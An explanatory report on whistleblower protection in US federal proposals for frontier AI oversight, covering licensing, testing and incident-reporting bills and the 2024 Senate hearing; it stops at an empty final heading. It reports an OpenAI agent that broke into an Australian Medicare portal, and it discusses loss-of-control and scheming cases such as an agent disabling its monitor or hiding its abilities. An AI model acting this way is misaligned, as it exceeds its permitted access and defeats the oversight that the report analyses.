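# Whistleblower provisions in federal proposals for frontier AI oversight

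## How a regulator learns what happens inside an AI company

Whistleblower provisions are legal rules that protect people who report wrongdoing or danger from inside an organization. In US federal AI policy, they are part of a wider debate about how the government should oversee the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed to license and audit these developers, test their models and require the companies to report accidents. Most of the proposals apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The proposals would put different federal bodies in charge, from a new agency to an office in the Department of Commerce, and only some of the proposals protect employees who report problems. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

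An AI regulator starts out knowing less than the developer, which tests its models before outsiders have access to them and may use some of them only in-house. The regulator's knowledge depends on which channels carry information out of the company and who controls each one.

### Who controls the information

Most of the channels under discussion appear in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House in July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the information.

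Registration would give the regulator the least information, since it identifies developers and their contacts but reveals nothing about their models. A "large" developer would have to file a yearly statement of its names, offices, main owners and contact people in order to build or run a frontier model. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The penalty for a missing or false statement would be $10,000 a day.

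A regulator can learn much more from the developer's own tests, but the developer decides which tests to run and how hard to push the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a company releasing a new frontier model to publish a report with the results of the risk assessments it ran under its own safety framework. The company could redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but it would have to send the Under Secretary the full report. The bill forbids knowingly false statements in the report, but that ban does not help the regulator when the company never ran a relevant test.

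Government testing lets the state evaluate a model itself, but for now the developer decides whether to submit it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that asks developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Government testers choose their own methods and write up the results, but they can examine only the version they receive, in the time they have. Testing a model also does not show them how managers dealt with an earlier warning about it.

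The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside audit, and the company has more control over the first. For the yearly compliance audit, a large developer would hire and pay the auditor, could restrict note-taking, and would receive the report first. It would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same redacted copy to the Under Secretary. (Another subsection requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions, so the bill is inconsistent on this point.) The biggest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a federal license. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits the company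 had put on its access. This would be a much better source of information for the regulator, but the company would still pick the IVO and would open its records "upon request", so the auditor would have to know what to ask for.

Incident reports depend on company staff to judge whether an event must be reported. The bill requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm on a catastrophic scale, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Because the 72 hours start only when the developer learns of an incident, a developer that monitors its systems poorly has less to report. If someone discovers that a developer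 has concealed an incident, the developer faces fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The remaining source is insiders, meaning employees, former employees and contractors. They are the only source whose information the company does not select. But the company can use confidentiality agreements, the stock that makes up much of their pay, and the threat of dismissal to discourage them from reporting. The FRONTIER Act would open its confidential incident channel to the public, so an employee could presumably use it. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but "may" review the others. An insider usually sees only part of a project, and can be wrong or have a grievance. A regulator has to check a tip before acting on it, which requires the power to demand documents or send in an inspector.

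### The Medicare portal breach

A case from Australia illustrates how much a company can know before a government does. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. On June 18, US time (early on June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data.

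OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon, and word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

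The email came 83 days after the breach. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the first 54 days, and neither a reporting duty nor a whistleblower law helps when nobody has noticed a breach. For the next 29 days, people at the company knew and the Australian government did not. An employee could have reported the breach during that time. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone wanted to, or kept quiet out of fear, so the case is not evidence that an insider would have changed the outcome. It is also unclear what a US incident rule would have done. The 72-hour limit in the FRONTIER Act would have applied only if the breach counted as a critical safety incident, perhaps as a loss of control, and the report would have gone to the US government.

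### What whistleblower protection consists of

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger at an organization to someone who might act on it. American law does not automatically protect whistleblowers. Employers can dismiss most private-sector workers for any reason that no law forbids. They can therefore fire such a worker for telling a regulator about a safety problem, unless a statute or, in some states, a court-made rule forbids it.

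Statutes protect whistleblowers with an anti-retaliation clause, which forbids an employer to punish a worker for a protected report and gives the worker a remedy. Whether a report is protected depends on its subject, its recipient and how the worker makes it. Suppose an engineer believes that her company left a bad test result out of its report to the government. The subject qualifies if the clause covers false statements to the government. The recipient qualifies if she goes to the regulator or, under many statutes, to her own supervisor, but a newspaper often does not qualify. These clauses commonly require a reasonable belief rather than proof, so she can be mistaken and still be protected. She may lose that protection if she copies far more confidential material than her report needs.

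Retaliation can mean dismissal, demotion, threats or the loss of stock. The remedy for a worker who wins her case is her job back, lost pay, damages and legal costs. To win, she has to connect the punishment with her report, which is often difficult. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mentions a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. In disputes like this, much of the evidence about motive is in the employer's files.

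An anti-retaliation clause deals only with the worker and the employer. It does not oblige a regulator to read the report, let alone investigate.

### The gap in existing law

The United States has no general whistleblower statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees and lets them disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. For private companies, Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd–Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. A nuclear technician, an airline mechanic and an accountant at a listed company each rely on a different statute, with its own deadlines and list of protected subjects.

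No federal statute does the same for AI developers. Their employees can use existing laws where they apply, for instance if a company deceives its investors. But as Sayidali and colleagues argue, private-sector laws generally protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning that a model is dangerous tends not to qualify. State law is uneven too, and by their account most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations. Their article is an opinion piece in favor of new legislation, and the rule has exceptions. Railroad workers, for example, are protected when they report a hazardous safety condition, but none of these exceptions was written for AI laboratories.

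On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments. Without effective oversight, they reasoned, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone but the companies. Ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient, they wrote, "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who thought a company had tested a model too little before release, for example, would have had trouble naming a law it had broken.

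Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. Sayidali and colleagues recount that one of the former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The signatories asked the companies, not Congress, to end non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and to support a culture that tolerates open criticism. They also wanted the companies to promise not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, and should not release confidential information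 unnecessarily. Voluntary promises leave a company to judge its own conduct, however, and at least one signatory wanted more. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing that September that an independent oversight organization, such as the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in their 2023 framework, would be an important step.

### From framework to law

The proposals are at very different stages, so a missing whistleblower clause does not mean the same thing in each. A framework outlines aims without statutory language. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists recent frameworks from Senators Mark Warner and Maria Cantwell. When a framework of a page or two does not mention whistleblowers, its sponsors may not have got to the subject yet. A discussion draft has full legal text but has not been introduced.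 Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026 to collect comments before formally introducing it. An omission at that stage is more likely to be deliberate.

The FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical form and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Senate can pass a bill faster by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) notes. Senator Chuck Grassley sought unanimous consent for his AI Whistleblower Protection Act in late September. The bill was still pending in November,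 according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Any of these bills still pending when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start from the beginning, this time before Democratic majorities in both chambers. The text may well change too. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte.

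The bill's short history also raises the question of where whistleblower protection belongs. The June draft both set duties for developers and protected workers who report problems. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole, so its authors split it up. The duties for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes all nine sections of that act, and none concerns whistleblowers.

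Grassley's bill only protects whistleblowers, so it could pass while Congress is still arguing about audits and state law, and it would protect workers even without an AI regulator. A combined bill can more easily link that protection to other rules. It can require incident reports, which makes hiding an incident unlawful, and it can also protect the employee who reveals a hidden incident, name the office that receives the report, and give that office the power to check it. But a dispute unrelated to whistleblowers could defeat the whole bill.

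## Licensing and pre-release review in the proposals of 2023 and 2024

The early Senate proposals for frontier AI focused on the release of models. They would have required a developer to get a license before offering a model to the public, or at least to give officials a chance to object. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework of this kind in September 2023. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published another in April 2024 and turned it into a bill, S. 5616, that December.

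None of these texts contains a whistleblower clause or uses the word "whistleblower". A summary could easily credit the Blumenthal–Hawley framework with whistleblower protection by mistake, because witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2024 praised the framework and asked for such protection in the same testimony.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Their short outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would cover more companies than the later proposals. It applies to developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, with no computing threshold.

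A company would first register with a new, independent oversight body and file information about its models. To get a license, it would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit license applicants. The framework leaves open whether the body could also audit license holders, and what would happen if a company let one of these programs lapse.

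After release, the developer would still have to tell users and business customers about the model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. The oversight body would run a public database of models and significant adverse incidents. It could take enforcement action itself, possibly alongside state attorneys general, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the company.

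The license is supposed to give the regulator leverage. When Senator John Kennedy asked at the 2024 hearing what good licensing would do, David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, compared it to law and medicine, where people who violate the profession's code can no longer practice. The threat of losing a license works only if the regulator finds out about the violation. Under the framework, the company would describe its own programs, run its own tests and make the first judgment about which events were adverse incidents. An audit would provide a check, but an auditor can read a well-written safety policy without learning whether managers follow it.

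In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the same hearing, Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described an internal deployment safety board meant to coordinate safety between OpenAI and Microsoft. She cited public reports that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. A licensing official who read only a description of the approval process would have had no reason to worry, but employees who knew about the launch could have told the official that Microsoft had bypassed the process.

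An employee's report would be most useful while the oversight body was deciding on a license, since auditors could use it to find the right records. It could also expose an incident that the company had left out of the public database. But the employee would risk her job, and the framework's private lawsuits would not help her if she lost it. They are for people harmed by a company's "models and systems", and her complaint would be about her employer's conduct.

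### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

The four senators sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group in April 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, presents it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from future AI models, and invites comments by May 17. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but mistakenly labels it "enacted", although Congress never voted on it.

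The framework covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for one of four sensitive fields, such as bioengineering. Oversight would begin with the companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI, which would have to report big purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and check who their customers were.

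Starting before training, a developer would have to notify the oversight body that it was developing a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft. The framework says developers "could be required" to report on these steps, so the reporting duty was undecided.

The developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before release. The evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four dangers. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public with limits on its use.

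The hardware reports would give the government information that does not come from the developer. If a company rented enough computing power for a frontier model but never gave notice, officials could ask why. They would still need the evaluation to learn how the finished model behaves, and the framework does not specify who would carry it out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sent comments to Romney's office, *Re* (2024), asking the senators to explicitly require external audits. It wrote that AI labs should not be "responsible for grading their own homework". It also asked for evaluations both during training and before release, and wanted them to cover the risk that a model acts on its own in ways nobody intended. That risk can appear while a company is still training a model or using it internally, when no license application is pending.

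MIRI's letter, dated May 17, 2024, does not mention whistleblowers. It predates the "Right to Warn" letter from current and former AI company employees by eighteen days.

An insider's report could have mattered at the licensing stage, because the tiers give a developer a commercial reason to make its model look safe. Suppose a company applies to release a model openly, and one of its researchers has found a way to get dangerous biological instructions out of it. If the company leaves that finding out of its application, the model may end up in the low-risk tier. The researcher would have to report it before the license is granted, because the government cannot recall the weights once other people have downloaded them.

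She would also need to know where to send it. The framework offers four options for the oversight body:

- an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks;
- the Department of Commerce, using its standards institute and its export-control bureau;
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has experience with classified information;
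- a new agency.

The senators discuss the choice of oversight body in terms of expertise and coordination, but it would also affect whistleblowers. An interagency body might leave an employee unsure whom to contact. The Department of Energy would have experience handling the kind of detail that a report about nuclear risks might contain.

Some insiders would have had nothing to report under this framework, because their company's model fell below the threshold. MIRI pointed out that the computing power needed for a given level of capability was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 could be matched two years later with about an eighth as many. Unless the government lowered the threshold, the newer model would not require notice or a license, even if it was just as dangerous.

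### S. 5616

The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. The bill would assign oversight of frontier models to an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by an Under Secretary whom the Senate would have to confirm.

S. 5616 also drops the April framework's licensing requirement. A developer could release a frontier model unless the government prohibited it, instead of having to wait for the government's approval.

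The office would have a year from enactment to write the rules and design an evaluation. The evaluation would measure whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without the model. The office could not require it to test for anything else.

A developer that wanted to release a model would then go through these steps:

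1. It runs the prescribed evaluation itself.
2. It notifies the Under Secretary in writing and sends in the results.
3. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review", which must be finished within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. In a review, officials grade the results against a standard rubric, decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and check that the developer has followed the other rules. They can ask for more material.
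5. If the risks to national security are "insufficiently mitigated", the Under Secretary may prohibit release and must explain why.
6. The developer can ask for another review, which the Under Secretary must carry out within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking any rule in the act would bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

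*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test". This is a fair description, because the government would set the questions and the company would take the test without supervision. The press release also promises a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase but comes close to it in practice, because a model that the review office never reviews can go on the market. Nor does the bill expressly forbid a release while a review is under way, though the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation.

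At the Senate hearing three months earlier, Harris had warned about "shalls and mays". He said he had seen industry lobbyists in California persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may", which turned duties into options. S. 5616 uses "may", though nothing suggests that lobbying explains it. The Under Secretary would therefore need a reason to pick one model for review and let another through, and the main evidence available would be the developer's own results.

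Those results would depend on how hard the company tried. MIRI's letter explains that researchers have no reliable way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Two teams could run the same prescribed evaluation and reach different results because one spent longer looking for ways around the model's safeguards. Saunders, the former OpenAI employee, told the 2024 hearing that OpenAI often set a release date first and then decided how much safety work to do. Members of a team that had run out of time would know it, though the submitted results might not show it.

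The developer's report on cybersecurity has a similar weakness. S. 5616 would require companies to follow federal security standards and report how they had done so. The office "may" create ways to verify this, but would not have to. Saunders testified that for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His account covers one company before any such rules existed, but it describes the kind of problem that an engineer notices and a compliance report can miss.

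The effect of an insider's disclosure under S. 5616 would depend heavily on its timing. If a company avoided the process by claiming that its model was below the threshold, an employee who knew the size of the training run could expose this, and the company could face daily fines. If the company had given notice, an insider's warning could persuade the Under Secretary to open a review. During the review, an insider could tell officials which files to request, which would be especially useful because the bill gives officials no express power to search a company's offices or question its staff.

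After the 90 days, a report would be much less useful. The bill has no procedure for reopening the review of a model that is already on the market, and only a developer whose model the Under Secretary has prohibited can get a second review. If the employee could show that the company had broken the testing rules, the office could still fine it, and the Attorney General could go to court. But if the company had followed the rules and someone discovered the danger later, it is hard to see what the office could do. Anthropic has since proposed a stronger version of pre-release review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

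The penalties also leave a gap. The prison term applies to releasing a prohibited model, so a manager who avoided a prohibition by removing a bad result from the submission would not face it. The company might have to pay the daily fine for failing to submit its results as required, but it would pay nothing under S. 5616 for dismissing the employee who revealed the removal.

The review would also not cover models used only within the company, because S. 5616 defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". An internal agent like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal could therefore operate without review. An employee who feared losing control of such a system would have something important to report, but might not be able to name a rule in the bill that the company had broken.

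The bill had little chance of passing. The senators introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and Romney had presented it as a starting point for discussion.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

One licensing proposal from this period did include whistleblower protection, but it came from an advocacy group. On April 9, 2024, a week before the Romney group's framework appeared, the Center for AI Policy (2024) published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, model legislation whose full text members of Congress could introduce or borrow from. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a blog post that reproduces the announcement, lists six key provisions, the last of which is "Whistleblower protection measures for reporting concerns or violations."

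The word "concerns" suggests that the Center wanted to protect employees who reported a danger even when nobody had broken a rule. Such protection would have addressed the complaint about existing law that the "Right to Warn" signatories made eight weeks later. The one-line description leaves open whether contractors qualify, whom a worker may tell and what she can recover.

The model bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems into four levels of concern. There would initially be no restrictions on systems whose final training run took less than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Romney group's proposals. A developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks, the developer would have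 to report the result and stop training. High-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment.

Insiders could have helped the agency at several of these points. The monthly tests would happen inside the company, and a developer close to the 80% mark would have reason to prefer a lower score. A training permit would depend partly on the company's plan for halting a run if the system developed in unexpected ways, and only people close to the run would know whether the company had followed that plan.

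The permits also exposed the model bill to criticism. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before publication. The blogger dismissed this as a reflex but objected that the agency would score applicants on their reputation as well as their plans, which could let officials favor some companies and shut out others. Neither criticism concerned whistleblowers, but either one gave members of Congress a reason to vote against the whole bill.

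By July, the Center had a more modest plan for the months before the election. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cites the short congressional calendar and the difficulty of passing major legislation, and seeks consensus on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. The Center continued to support licensing, and the following April it published a new version of its model bill, with permits based on private audits. Its summary on *Model Legislation* (2025) does not list whistleblower protection among the main policies, though a short summary is weak evidence of what the full text contains. The Center also wrote a paper with three other groups, *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

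### The hearing of September 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee took up the subject on September 17, 2024, at a hearing with four people who had worked at AI companies or served on their boards. The witnesses were Toner, Saunders, Harris and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who then worked at the AI company Hugging Face. Blumenthal called the framework a draft and said he was open to strengthening it.

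Three of the four witnesses asked for better protection of whistleblowers. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) lists it among basic measures, along with transparency rules, outside audits and clearer liability. Toner wanted employees to have legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact and legal protection. He also supported the framework's oversight body and recommended mandatory testing by third parties. Mitchell supported more help for whistleblowers in a single sentence of her opening statement.

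Harris, by contrast, told Senator Dick Durbin that the framework already contained the key elements he would recommend. He named licensing and registration, liability, and ways of showing which content comes from AI, but not whistleblower protection.

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to say more about whistleblowers. Saunders said that OpenAI gave all departing employees a non-disparagement agreement and required them to keep the agreement itself secret. He did not think banning such agreements would be enough, because employees did not know which part of the government understood their concerns and wanted to talk to someone with "some ability to act on them". He said legislation should create points of contact as well as protections, and should protect employees who report a suspected risk to society even when no law has been broken.

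Mitchell said she had to teach herself when whistleblowing was allowed and when it would breach a confidentiality agreement. Ideally, she said, an employee considering a report could call an agency, describe the problem hypothetically, and find out what to do next. Companies could also explain the rules to new staff at orientation. As things stood, a potential whistleblower faced the company's lawyers alone and might lose the salary she needed to hire a lawyer.

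Toner's answer bears most directly on how licensing relates to whistleblower protection. She said many worrying practices in the industry were legal, so employees could not tell whether existing protections applied to them. They might have to guess whether a safety problem was enough of a financial issue to fall under securities law. She concluded that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

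This argument can support either approach. Licensing rules would make more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal, so even a clause that protected only reports of violations would cover more employees. For instance, a developer that skipped a required test would have broken the law, and an employee who reported it could cite a specific violation. But rules cover only the risks that legislators have thought of. The evaluation required by S. 5616 would not have covered loss of control, so an employee worried about that risk would still have needed Saunders's wider standard.

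Blumenthal called Toner's point "really important" and restated it for the record, then moved on to whether companies reward employees for safety work. Neither he nor any other senator promised to add a whistleblower clause to the framework. He told Durbin he hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly". S. 2938, the testing bill he and Hawley introduced a year later, has no whistleblower clause either.

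S. 5616 came three months after the hearing. The Senate had by then heard public testimony on whistleblower protection, so timing is a less plausible explanation for its absence from the bill than for its absence from the April framework. The sponsors' press release gives no reason for the omission. The sponsors may have wanted to keep a national security bill narrow, or they may not have considered the issue.

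Demand for whistleblower protection continued outside the licensing debate. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces it to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which helped persuade employees, commentators and lawmakers that existing law had gaps. This led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in 2025 with senators from both parties.

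## Testing and incident-reporting bills of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would require government testing instead of the licenses they proposed in their 2023 framework. Other members of Congress followed in 2026 with the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, bills that would make developers report accidents or let officials shut down a dangerous model. None of the three bills has a whistleblower clause, although each deals with events that company staff would often notice first.

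### S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, beginning when it takes steps to start the training run. On request, it would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Refusing is itself a violation, so the fine could start before any release.

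The department would test the models under classified conditions, using red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and give the developer a formal report. Government testers would therefore see far more than under S. 5616, where the developer ran the evaluation itself. S. 2938 requires a developer to take part and supply what the department requests, but the developer can then release the model even if it performed badly. S. 5616 would have let an Under Secretary prohibit the release.

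Hawley and Blumenthal left the permanent rules for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, and update it every year. In the plan, the Secretary would analyze the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The Secretary would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, advise whether a new office or agency is necessary, and assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

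The plan does not have to cover whistleblower protection, though the Secretary could include it under "regulatory oversight structures". If the first plan left it out, Congress could still write its own clause.

The definitions in S. 2938 show why the omission matters. The department's tests are meant to measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior". A loss-of-control scenario can be a system that disobeys its instructions, changes its own safety constraints without authorization, works beyond the scope its operators intended, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. Read literally, this definition is broad enough to cover a coding assistant that edits the wrong file. Scheming behavior means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for instance by hiding what it can do.

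Most of these events would first appear in training logs, internal tests or the company's own use of the model. Suppose an engineer reviews an overnight run and finds that an AI agent switched off the script monitoring it. Her managers find out when she tells them, but the Energy Department finds out only if it requests the right log or its testers get the model to do the same thing again. A model that hides its abilities from its developer may also hide them from the government.

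S. 2938 does not require anyone to report an incident that meets its definition, which it uses only for testing and research. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough" and urged lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting. The yearly updates to Congress would be a poor substitute for such reporting because they would draw on what the program had learned from its own testing. The bill also does not specify where an engineer could report an incident, or protect her if she did.

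### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports, which S. 2938 does not. In addition to the 72-hour report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of its assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

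The Under Secretary would write the rules and collect the reports, but the Attorney General would sue for the penalties. State attorneys general who opted in to receive incident reports could sue as well. The Secretary of Commerce could separately issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

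The act leaves out the whistleblower provisions in the Great American AI Act draft. The closest substitute available to employees is the confidential incident-reporting channel, which is open to the public but fairly limited.

The channel is for critical safety incidents, and a report must explain why the event counts as one. A second channel, for catastrophic risks that have not yet led to an incident, is open only to large developers. An employee who believes a planned release is dangerous would have no obvious place to report it. The annual report to Congress covers only incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, so it would omit any employee report that the office ignored.

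The act would restrict access to incident reports to officials who need to know. This would help an employee who wants to stay anonymous, but if only a handful of people knew about the incident, her employer might still guess who reported it. Nothing in the act would then stop the company from firing her.

### The Secure AI Development Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) on July 21. Its main provision would require providers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Providers would also have to enter the model in a public registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

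The bill would not let the NSA stop a release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the provider would not need government approval or have to fix the problems testers found. The NSA would share guidance, and the provider could decide what to do with it. The law firm also notes that the bill has no provision for tests that cannot be finished in 21 days.

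The Attorney General would enforce the access requirement after a notice from the director of NIST. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market, but the provider would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Detection is especially important because a company that skipped the process could avoid the fine entirely by complying once the government noticed.

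Warner's bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities and has no computing threshold. A model counts if it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This avoids the outdated thresholds that MIRI warned about, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is covered, because the developer's test results are the best evidence of what an unreleased model can do. An employee who had seen those results could tell the government that a company was wrongly treating its model as exempt.

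The testing and registry provisions do not protect that employee. King & Spalding's analysis mentions no whistleblower protection in the bill, although it focuses on companies' duties and may have omitted such a clause. Under the testing section, a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop ways for companies to evaluate the risks posed by staff with access to their systems. Such checks make sense against theft and sabotage, but a company could use the same monitoring to find an employee gathering documents for a whistleblower report.

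S. 5061 would also have NIST create a voluntary system through which companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could share information on confirmed or suspected AI incidents. An incident includes any event that materially increases the risk to life, health, property or the environment, so a near miss could qualify. The list of contributors does not mention individual employees, so an engineer might have to give her information to an advocacy group or a university researcher to submit, and she would be taking the risk of a disclosure to an outsider.

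### The AI Kill Switch Act

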